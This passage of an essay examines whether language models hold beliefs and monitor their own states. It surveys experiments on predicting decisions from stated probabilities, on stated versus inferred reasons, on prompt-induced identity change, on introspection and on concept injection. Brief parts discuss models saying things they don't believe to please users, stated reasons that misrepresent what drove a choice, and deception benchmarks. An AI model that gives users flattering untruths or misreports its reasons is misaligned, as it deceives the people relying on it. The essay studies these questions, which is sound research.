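Many philosophers find these definitions too generous. Schwitzgebel himself notes that, on purely behavioural views, a figure carved from solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like someone who believed this. No such figure is physically possible. A well-known example by the philosopher Ned Block, which Smith and colleagues mention, is easier to imagine. It is an enormous table that lists a reply to every message. The table could hold a conversation as well as the system whose replies it had copied, but it would only be looking them up.

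Congdon has a similar complaint about quasi-belief. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about its users. The difference between ELIZA and a current model seems to Congdon to be more than a matter of degree, and using the same terms for both leaves it unexplained.

Schwitzgebel replies to critics who think belief depends on internal structure by asking why people care about beliefs. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan acts, feels and reasons in just the same way but has a very different internal structure. If philosophers said that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, everyone else would need a word for what the two share, and would use that word more than either of the others. This is a good argument for saying that aliens with unusual brains have beliefs. It is a weaker argument for saying that the lookup table does,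 because Trina and Jordan share feelings as well as behaviour, and the table presumably has no feelings.

The definitions might also fit anything. An observer could say that a model answering at random desires to write exactly that sequence of answers. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder accepts that an observer can explain any behaviour by supposing bizarre enough beliefs and desires. He concludes that beliefs help with prediction only if the observer also has a standard for how a rational agent would act on them. Predictability is not enough to show belief either, since a clock is predictable but has no beliefs about the time.

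Even a vacuum cleaner has some quasi-beliefs, so it is unsurprising that a language model does too. It is more useful to ask how much of the model's behaviour they predict. Goldstein and Levinstein judged the evidence on models' behaviour inconclusive. They were impressed by coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains a bug and wants to fix it. However, users supply these goals, most agents begin each session without memories of the last, and different parts of their training and instructions may encourage conflicting behaviour.

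Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem, because asking a question slightly differently can change what a model does. They suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent with its own stable beliefs, or that a single agent might have a stable goal, such as pleasing users, and often say things it doesn't believe. A weakness of explaining inconsistency as lying is that almost any set of contradictory answers would then be compatible with stable beliefs. They call for more research into how models behave across many different prompts.

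### Predicting a model's choices from one number

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number representing how strongly a model believes something could predict its answers to many differently worded questions in three domains.

- **Kidney disease.** The model read a patient's profile and decided whether to recommend screening for chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this game, most players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model read what one player could see and decided whether to vote against another player.
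- **Survey experiments.** The model read the materials for two versions of a social science experiment and made decisions that depended on which version would produce the higher average result.

Each domain had 500 cases, and the researchers asked nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 questions about each case. Three questions were about how likely something was. The models answered one with a number, one on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing among five ranges. The other 13 questions required a decision. One was the plain decision described above, and 12 included a rule or payoffs that determined when to act.

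Suppose a model states that a player called Jamie has a 60 percent probability of being a werewolf. One of the questions describes a bet that gains 2 points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses 1 point if not. The expected value of the bet is each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, added together:

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8

Declining the bet pays nothing, so a model that chooses by expected value should accept at any probability p for which 2p − (1 − p) is greater than zero, which means any p above one third.

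A second question presents the same choice in terms of mistakes, with sparing a werewolf twice as bad as voting against an innocent player. At 60 percent, the expected loss is 1.2 for sparing Jamie (0.6 × 2) and 0.4 for voting against Jamie (0.4 × 1). The two losses would be equal at a probability of one third. A third question is an instruction to vote against Jamie if the probability is at least 33.3 percent. The right decision is therefore the same under all three framings. Smolin and Wilder also used bets that won 4, 9 and 19 points, with matching penalties and thresholds in the other two questions. If a bet gains r points or loses 1, the threshold is 1/(r + 1), so the thresholds for these bets are 20, 10 and 5 percent.

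A model that says 60 percent and then declines the first bet seems to contradict itself. Smolin and Wilder did not take this as proof that it has no belief, since people are also bad at turning vague beliefs into exact numbers. They assumed instead that each case has a hidden degree of belief, z, and that every answer reflects it imperfectly. For decisions, they used this formula:

logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z)

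Here logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)), which converts a probability into a positive or negative number of any size. The researchers estimated α and β from the model's answers. Together they set the threshold, the value of z at which the model acts half the time, and β sets how sharply its choices change around that point. For example, α = 2.77 and β = 4 put the threshold at one third. The model then acts 99 percent of the time when z is 0.6 and 6 percent of the time when z is 0.2. With α = 0.35 and β = 0.5, the threshold is the same, but the model acts 63 percent of the time when z is 0.6 and 41 percent when z is 0.2, so its degree of belief is a poor predictor of what it will do.

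Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief could only make the action more likely. Without such restrictions, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour, and a good fit would be meaningless. They also set the scale of z by assuming that the probabilities a model states equal z on average.

They estimated the constants on most cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they worked out z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse. Their main measure was concordance, a version of AUROC that also works for answers with more than two options. Guessing scores 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers (R²). Less capable models scored much lower. Allowing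 each case a second hidden number, or replacing the formula with a more flexible curve, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

A harder test was to predict answers to a kind of question that had played no part in estimating the constants. For this, Smolin and Wilder put the threshold τ implied by each question into the formula and used the same α and β for every framing:

logit Pr(act) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

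They could then estimate the constants from, say, thresholds and costs, and predict how the model would respond to bets. They also used two domains to predict the third. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even when both the framing and the domain were new, with an AUROC close to 1 and an R² of about 0.6 to 0.8. This would be surprising if a model had one habit for bets and an unrelated one for medical thresholds. For weaker models, the predictions became significantly worse.

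The reason may be that, judging by the estimated thresholds, weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent rule, while the strongest models treated the framings nearly alike. Smolin and Wilder think that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, because they bet or act more often as z rises, but are poor at converting those degrees into numbers and decisions. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether turning down a favourable bet is irrational, since it could reflect a dislike of risk.

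For the best models, a single stated probability gave more than 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so researchers can often learn such a model's degree of belief by asking for it. Another test checked whether decisions contained information about the truth that z lacked. If a model recommended screening ill patients more often than z could explain, it would be acting on something besides z. For highly capable models, this excess was small, below 5 percent in relative terms.

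Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything, because their study measured only how well beliefs predict behaviour. A hospital's risk calculator that computes one score and compares it with different thresholds would do well on the same test, but few people would say it believes a patient is ill. Smolin and Wilder also did not look for z in the models' activations, where a representationalist would want it to meet conditions such as coherence and use.

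The results weaken the argument from instability. At least for these tasks, capable models' answers are stable enough across differently worded questions to meet a weak definition of belief. But each question was asked separately and came with a full description of the case, so the experiment did not test whether a model's beliefs would stay consistent over a long project, as an agent's would have to.

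### The reasons a model gives

A model that reports its degree of belief well may still be a poor guide to why it made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without reasoning. The models chose between two invented options that differed on four attributes, with neither option better on all four, and named the attribute that mattered most. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each of which could be low, medium or high.

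From a model's choices on 400 problems, they estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute:

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is the number of levels by which option A is better than option B on an attribute, and each β is the weight of that attribute. Suppose the weights are 2 for efficacy, 1.5 for safety and 0.5 for adherence, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on adherence, one level worse on safety and equal on durability. The sum is 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, which gives an 82 percent probability of choosing A. Efficacy contributes most to this choice, so if the model's output gives adherence as the main reason, the stated reason does not match the inferred one.

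Freedman and Toni then compared these predictions with the models' answers to 100 new problems.

| Subject of the choice | Choice matched the prediction | Stated reason matched the inferred one |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policies | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All three | 80.4% | 61.0% |

The models did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never gave the irrelevant attribute as their reason. Some of the mismatches also occurred when two attributes had similar weight. The stated reason differed from the inferred reason 42 percent of the time in the quarter of cases where the inferred reason was least clear, compared with 11 percent in the quarter where it was clearest.

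The inferred reasons come from a statistical model and could be wrong, so Freedman and Toni tested them against the stated reasons. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, they removed the information about one attribute. The language model's choice changed in 59 percent of these cases when they removed the inferred reason and in 36 percent when they removed the stated reason. The inferred reason was usually the better guide to what the choice depended on, though the stated one was often relevant too.

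They call the result "superficial belief", meaning priorities that guide a model's choices but that it can only partly put into words. The weights arguably reflect desire more than belief, because they measure how much safety matters to a choice and not how safe the drug is, and an interpretationist needs both desire and belief. The study also used smaller and older models than the strongest ones Smolin and Wilder tested, so newer models may explain themselves better. Even so, a model that reports probabilities well may not report its reasons for acting on them well.

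### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Weak definitions also need a way to tell whether a model has changed its belief or is only playing along. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers often overlook this. Many tests for deception establish what a model believes in one conversation and treat a contrary statement in another as a lie. But the prompt in the second conversation may have changed what the model believes.

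Their main example is a prompt telling Gemini that it is Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it say otherwise without convincing evidence or forceful prompts that resembled attempts to bypass its safeguards. The effects of more fanciful prompts were easier to undo. Some of these prompts, from the MASK benchmark, cast the model in a dramatic role, such as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. When the researchers wrote "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked the model about itself, it almost always said it was Gemini. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" also lacked the plain statement's lasting effect, which suggests that Gemini was not just obeying instructions. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity.

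That change would not be unreasonable, because a model has little evidence about which model it is apart from its training and its prompt, and Schwitzgebel's definition of belief* allows for changes in response to evidence. However, such a change makes beliefs harder to infer. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, they may know neither its desires nor its beliefs. In a plain conversation, they also can't compare its words with its actions, because its words are its only actions. Smolin and Wilder's experiment partly avoided this difficulty by stating the payoffs in most of the decision questions, which left mainly the belief to infer.

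Congdon thinks changes of this kind make the notion of quasi-belief unhelpful. An instruction to act as a villain can instantly reverse what a model appears to believe, and he would call the result a prediction that depends heavily on context, not a psychological state. But he infers the model's beliefs too quickly from what the villain says. As Sturgeon and colleagues found with their historical characters, a model can speak fluently in character while its truth probe scores barely change. An interpretationist can't appeal to a probe, but can look at more of the behaviour. Pretence is a better explanation than belief if the model drops the villain's opinions as soon as someone tells it to stop, but belief becomes the better explanation if the model keeps acting on them when nothing in the conversation calls for a villain.

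### The network, the conversation or the persona

If a model's outputs identify it as Gemini in one conversation and as Qwen in another, attributing both beliefs to the network means attributing contradictory beliefs to it. Attributing each belief to a separate conversation avoids the contradiction.

Chalmers takes this second view. He argues that the things people talk to are virtual entities, each tied to the thread of one conversation. According to Congdon's account of the paper, Chalmers reaches this view by ruling out alternatives. The weights are only numbers, and do nothing until a computer runs them. The hardware is a poor candidate because one machine handles many conversations at once, and any of them may move to another machine. The model can also change partway through a conversation without the user seeming to talk to someone new. The text of the conversation does continue, and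 each new step of processing inherits it much as a person inherits memories.

Such an entity can be real even if it is spread over many machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart. The cart also depends on computers in many places, yet customers can put things in it and find them there later.

Congdon doubts that threads are as unified as this suggests. A program could switch between two models after every token, and he expects the text would still be coherent. He proposes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens, each produced by some weights from the text before it. Threads that short would be useless for explaining beliefs, because a belief has to last long enough to affect what comes next. On Chalmers's view, steps are connected if they belong to the same conversation, whichever weights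 produce them.

A persona is another candidate. It doesn't always coincide with a conversation, since the same assistant character appears in millions of conversations and a single conversation may contain a story in which two characters disagree. Keeling and Street (2026) describe characters as person-like things that at least appear to have stable psychological dispositions. They report that the philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that characters have beliefs or any other mental states. Several models may help produce a character's words within one conversation, so Birch concludes that the character is not a single continuing mind. He thinks users project the character onto the text. Chalmers starts from much the same facts about the hardware but thinks they show only that the entity is virtual.

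Wilder explains that a contradiction between two of a network's personas counts against the network having coherent beliefs at all if it is a single agent beneath all its personas, whereas each persona can still be coherent if the network is a platform that simulates many agents.

To measure part of this, Smolin and Wilder gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 a case, such as a game of Werewolf, and had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about it without asking for a number. From the end of each piece, they asked five times for a probability. With 30 cases in each domain, this gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model and domain. Which piece of reasoning came before the question accounted for about half of the variation among answers to the same case. The piece of reasoning should have made no difference if the belief came entirely from the weights and the description of the case.

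In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Answers from one branch predicted other answers from the same branch better than answers from a different branch, sometimes by a large margin, but predictions across branches were still useful. They conclude that conversations with the same network tend to have similar beliefs because they share what the network learned in training, but each conversation can also develop beliefs of its own.

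These results come from only two models, neither of them among the most capable. The half is a proportion, so it does not show how far apart the branches were, and for a question such as the capital of Spain they would hardly differ. A network can run both branches at once, so one can hold that Jamie is probably a werewolf while the other holds the opposite, and neither has access to the other's reasoning. A person who thought through the same game twice might also reach two different conclusions, and nobody would count two people, but the person would reach them one after the other and could give up the first. This difference favours Chalmers's answer for beliefs that a model forms during a conversation, while the network remains a reasonable owner for beliefs that nearly all its conversations share. The same method could test personas, by checking whether answers given in one character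 predict those given in another, but Smolin and Wilder compared only branches of reasoning.

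## Monitoring one's own confidence and internal states

Self-monitoring means tracking one's own states or outputs and using or reporting what one tracks. For example, a person who thinks through the same game of Werewolf twice and reaches opposite conclusions may notice the conflict and go back over the evidence. A language model's ability to monitor itself does not by itself show that it has beliefs, because the states or outputs it tracks may not be beliefs.

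Self-monitoring includes estimating whether an answer is right, predicting one's own behaviour, detecting an internal state, and using what one detects to change course. A man adding up a restaurant bill does all four if he is 90 percent sure of the total, predicts that he will round up the tip, notices that he is getting tired, and checks the sum again for that reason. A person can do some of these things well without doing the others. The man's wife might predict the tip better than he does, and many people notice that they are tired but don't check their work.

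### Estimating whether an answer is right

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 75 right, but they state different levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on 50 questions, 60% on the other 50 | 45 and 30 | 0 |
| 90% on all 100 | 75 | 0.15 |
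| 75% on all 100 | 75 | 0 |

The error is the average gap between each level of confidence and the share of right answers at that level, weighted by how often the model used that level. The model that always states 90 percent has an error of |0.90 − 0.75| = 0.15. The model that always states 75 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help a user decide which answers to check.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that three early language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, gave their answers poorly calibrated probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability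 that it was true. They also trained models to estimate whether they knew the answer before proposing one. These estimates rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint, as they should, but they were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

Later work has added other ways to measure confidence. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a method that has a model answer the same question several times and treats similar answers as a sign of confidence. The most capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested in 2026 also stated probabilities that predicted their decisions well. Predicting decisions is different from being calibrated, since overconfident probabilities would predict a model's decisions just as well if the model consistently acted on them.

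Good calibration doesn't show that a model is monitoring its internal states, because the model could estimate its chances of answering correctly from the topic and wording of the question. A quiz contestant may put her chances on a question about medieval Bulgarian coinage at 5 percent because hardly anyone knows about it, and a stranger in the audience could make the same estimate for her. According to 1997 research by the psychologist Asher Koriat, people's judgements about their own memory can depend on cues such as how familiar the material seems.

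### Predicting one's own behaviour

Introspection is self-monitoring that uses internal states an outside observer can't access. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested for it by comparing a model's predictions about itself with a second model's predictions about the first.

Researchers gave a model a prompt, such as a series of animals to continue, and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they described the same prompt and asked about a property of the answer the model would give, such as its second letter, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would be the option that made more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

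The researchers then trained GPT-4o on as many examples of Llama 70B's behaviour as Llama had received. GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, but its accuracy in predicting Llama's answers was 17 percentage points lower than Llama's. In another test, they trained a model further to change its behaviour, and its predictions shifted to match the new behaviour without more training in prediction. However, the ability was narrow. Models could not predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help them with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

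Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves. If someone asks Ana what the second letter of her answer would be if she were asked to name the capital of Spain, she can think "Madrid" and read off the "a". This gives her an advantage over a stranger who doesn't know how she would answer. But she does it by thinking about Spain and spelling, without needing to examine her own mind.

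In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict their own behavior without special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. A model has to predict a particular word of its own answer, predict what it will decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning, identify which of several similar prompts led to one of its answers, and guess a secret word from clues it wrote in an earlier conversation. Models scored 38 to 60 percent on the first task. They all scored above 90 percent on the last, so that task hardly distinguishes between them.

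Across the benchmark, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them. If models had no advantage in predicting themselves, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.021). This is some evidence that models have access to information about themselves that other models lack, though it is much weaker evidence than a 17-point gap between two models with matching training.

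The result for ethical dilemmas is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 gave a snap judgement on each dilemma and, separately, predicted what it would conclude after reasoning step by step. The predictions were closer to its eventual conclusions than the snap judgements were. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a prediction spread attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking for a prediction may simply make a model consider the dilemma more carefully.

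The best-controlled experiment of this kind concerns preferences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes how Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose flats, fridges and holidays for 100 invented people. Random weights, such as 70 for price and −20 for size, determined the right choices, but the training data never included the weights. When the researchers asked the trained model how much each feature mattered, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices. Training it to report some weights accurately raised the correlation to 0.74 for other sets of choices. The original GPT-4o could not guess the weights, so common sense about what people want does not explain the result. However, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have stored a fact about the preferences during training, which it recalls without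 observing how it makes a choice.

### Detecting an injected concept

A model's descriptions of its thoughts may merely imitate its training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore put a known concept into a model's activations and tested whether the model could detect it.

Lindsey sets four requirements for introspective awareness. A report about an internal state must be accurate and depend causally on that state. The causal connection must run inside the model, not through text it has already written. Finally, the model must register the state as its own before reporting it. To see why the last requirement matters, suppose researchers push a model's activations toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as most answers would, and continue with "love" because the push has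 made that the most likely next word. It could do this without first registering the state.

For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words to get a direction representing the concept. He then added this direction to the activations of Claude models while asking them whether they detected an injected thought. Adding the direction for "bread" doesn't directly make the answer "yes" more likely, so this question avoids the problem with "love". In a related study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the prompt also states that the researcher will inject a thought on half of the trials.

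Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the 2025 experiments, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time when the injection used the most effective layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept. None of the released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". This did not make "yes" more common, so the injections were not just making the model agreeable.

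In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept was plainly affecting the output, even though the model reported no injection. The model also did much worse when the prompt didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that condition, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

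In another experiment, which did not ask Claude about its internal states, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. In its next reply, Claude called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that Claude's answer depended on its earlier activations as well as on whether the word fitted the text.

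### Measuring which answer dominates

Injected concepts are artificial, so it would be more useful to know whether models can monitor the states that arise when they answer a question. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) created a conflict between two answers. For example, a prompt might state that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving its final answer.

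To see which answer dominated the reasoning, the researchers took the activations at one token in one layer. They ran the model separately on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", put those activations in place of the "x", and let the model continue. If it wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as encoded in those activations. They repeated this for many tokens and layers:

dominance of Paris = activations that encode Paris / all activations checked

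If 60 percent of the activations encode Paris and 20 percent encode New York, the difference in dominance is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A negative difference means New York dominates. The table shows the median difference for factual questions.

| What the prompt added to the question | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.49 | 0.34 |
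| The false answer, stated as fact | 0.21 | −0.35 |
| The false answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| The false answer, from *Encyclopedia Britannica* | 0.20 | −0.40 |

The false answer became more dominant when it came from a better source, as it would with a person. The difference in dominance also predicted the final answer 90 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for counting how often each answer appeared in the written reasoning. Strengthening the losing answer in the activations reversed the model's final answer in 28 percent of cases, while random noise did so in about 5 percent.

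Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call these states beliefs only in the sense that they guide the answer. They say the measure doesn't show whether the model holds an answer to be true. Decoded text containing "not Paris" would still count toward the dominance of Paris, though such cases were rare. The measure concerns the concept of Paris, which is neither true nor false.

They then tested whether models could report their own dominance scores. They sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Without explaining what the labels meant, they showed a model 30 labeled questions and had it label new ones. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. Gemma was right 48 percent of the time for the true answer and 42 percent for the false one. Llama was right 46 and 54 percent of the time, respectively.

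A last experiment tested whether models respond to conflict between the two answers. Conflict counted as strong when both answers were prominent at the same points in the reasoning. When the prompt told Llama to trust the user if a conflict arose, it adopted the user's false answer in 39 percent of the cases with the least conflict and 53 percent of those with the most. When the prompt told it to trust its own knowledge instead, the rate fell from 11 percent with the least conflict to 7 percent with the most. Llama thus followed both instructions more often when the measured conflict was stronger. This comes closest to the fourth ability, using what one detects to change course, though a model could respond to conflict without representing it as conflict.

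### What the text gives away

Singh and colleagues doubt that these experiments show introspection in a strong sense. In their view, a report is introspective in that sense only if it depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the prompt alone, and comes from a state that represents another of the model's states. A model uses its activations to judge the mood of a film review, as it does for every task, but that doesn't mean it is monitoring them.

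The labelling test may fail the first condition. The labels come from the model's activations, but those activations come from the prompt, so the prompt may be enough to guess the labels. Singh and colleagues first checked this in an earlier experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which Llama labelled sentences about right and wrong actions. The correct labels came from a probe that distinguished the two kinds of action. Singh and colleagues trained a new probe on randomly shuffled data, so that its labels still depended on Llama's activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label, so it had apparently been classifying the sentences by their meaning.

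For the dominance scores, a trained linear probe received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", from before the network had processed them. The probe had no access to the rest of the prompt and no sign that anything in it was false, yet it labelled the questions at least as accurately as the models did.

| Labels to predict | The model | Probe with two names |
|---|---|---|
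| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe uses something simple, such as how common the names are. Models recall facts about famous places more reliably, so the name "France" may be enough for the probe to predict that the right answer will dominate.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probe learned from about 450 questions and the models from 30. It shows that the information is available in the names, but not that the models rely on it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also report that when Llama and Gemma had different dominance scores, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. Singh and colleagues do not discuss these results. Both models saw the same names in the prompt, so the names don't obviously explain this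 advantage.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and injected the false answer into Gemma's activations. Gemma then reported high dominance of the false answer for 47 percent of questions, up from 17 percent, while injecting an unrelated concept had little effect on the models' labels. These findings make it plausible that the models' reports draw on more than the text but, as the researchers acknowledge, don't establish the second condition. The injection changes the material from which a model computes its answer, and ordinary processing of that material could change the label.

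### Something unusual, or something unusual in oneself

Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because nothing in the prompt indicates whether an injection occurred. Singh and colleagues object that "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. A man with a cold may notice something unusual about the taste of his soup without noticing that his sense of taste has changed, and he might react the same way to bad soup.

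To separate the two possibilities, the researchers added "gaslight" trials, in which they did not edit the activations. They told the model at length in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and had to bring it into every reply. When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between an injected thought and no injection, it reported an injection on 11 percent of real injection trials and 48.5 percent of gaslight trials. It never reported one on trials with neither an injection nor a gaslight prompt.

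They then added "prompt manipulation" as a third choice. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B answered in one version of this test.

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added the gaslight text | 55% | 17% | 28% |

On most injection trials, Llama's answers indicated that something had happened, but they were almost evenly split on what it was. They were still somewhat sensitive to the difference, since Llama reported injected thoughts more than twice as often after injections as after gaslight text. It did worse in other versions of the test, and the other models also failed.

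These results don't show that Lindsey's Claude models would fail, because Singh and colleagues could test only models whose activations they could access. Passing wouldn't prove introspection either. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some activation exceeded a threshold, and it would be a reliable detector without representing its own states. A system that does represent its own states might still fail the test, because it might represent a thought about sushi without representing where the thought came from.

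Singh and colleagues say that better evidence would come from finding a state that represents "my processing is abnormal." Such a state should respond to many kinds of abnormality, not just to one measurement that happens to accompany injections, and other parts of the system should use it as information about the processing, for example to express less confidence. Researchers can look for it directly in a model's activations.

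### Inferring a setting from one's own text

Comșa and Shanahan defend a less demanding notion of introspection, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The probability of a token is proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the score the network gives it and T is the temperature. If "Madrid" scores one point more than "Seville", the odds in its favour are about 7 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 2 to 1 at 1.5.

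Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote, "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". It was not always right, but when it was, the temperature had shaped the sentence and the sentence had led to the answer. By contrast, when asked to describe how it had written a poem, a later version of Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan regard that report as an imitation of how people describe writing.

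In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova objects that the temperature example is only an inference from behaviour. Someone who reads a muddled paragraph might conclude that the writer was anxious, and could do this equally well whether or not they wrote it themselves. Gemini could have judged another model's sentence in the same way. But a person who feels hungry doesn't normally have to work out whether they are the one who is hungry, and many philosophers consider this essential to introspection. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge temperature better from their own text than from other models' text.

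Zakharova also argues that the less demanding notion covers self-regulation of every kind. A heating system may have a thermostat in each room, compare their readings, adjust the heating and send updates to the owner's phone. It tracks and reports its internal states, but few people would say that it introspects. Defenders of the notion could reply that introspection must be about mental states, and a heating system has none. Zakharova answers that exactly the same process could then count as introspection in one system but not in another.

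That last argument is persuasive about self-regulation, but less so about the word "introspection". Some philosophers think people learn about their own minds largely by interpreting their own behaviour, and on that view Gemini's inference is not so different from a person's. Lindsey's definition would exclude it, because the connection runs through text the model has already written. The choice of definition matters little for the question of belief, because the temperature is a setting someone chooses before the model runs, which nobody would call a belief.

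### Why monitoring does not make a belief

A model can correctly report its sampling temperature, which isn't a belief, so a model's accurate report of something about itself doesn't make that thing a belief. Similarly, Dennett held that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold, and self-monitoring doesn't affect whether he was right. Suppose an engineer adds a fault light that comes on when the sensor gives an impossible reading, such as −200 degrees. The thermostat now monitors itself, but the light shows only whether the sensor works, so it gives neither those who agree with Dennett nor those who disagree a reason to change their minds.

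A system can't monitor its beliefs unless it has some. But to know that it is monitoring beliefs, and not merely settings or activations, we have to know that the monitored states are beliefs. If a model accurately reports that Paris dominates its reasoning, the report must track some state in the model. Whether that state is a belief that Paris is the capital of France depends on what else it does, such as whether it fits with related states and guides decisions about where to find the French government.

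A lack of monitoring doesn't count much against belief either, because the dispositional, interpretationist and representational accounts do not require a believer to observe its own states. On one view of self-knowledge, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Alex Byrne, people can find out whether they believe something by asking whether it is true, without looking inward. Shah and Velleman said the same of deciding what to believe. A model that learned what it believes this way would not need the kind of inner monitor that Singh and colleagues failed to find.

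A system can detect a fault in itself and act on it without reconsidering the judgment that the fault affects. An engineer could build the thermostat to switch to a fixed safe setting whenever the fault light comes on. It would then detect a problem in itself and change its setting, but it would not reconsider whether the room is cold. A person who discovers that a thermometer is broken can reconsider this by opening the door and feeling the air.

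## What commitment adds to a functional belief

Someone who opens a door to feel whether a room is cold will normally stand by her answer until she has a reason to change it. Weak definitions of belief don't require this, and a hospital's risk calculator might satisfy some of them without standing by anything. In this section, a belief is *committed* if the believer takes the proposition as true, reasons from it in different settings, gives it up only for reasons, and is answerable for it. Several philosophers have described parts of this, but they mostly had people in mind, so applying their conditions to a language model takes some work.

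### Making up one's mind

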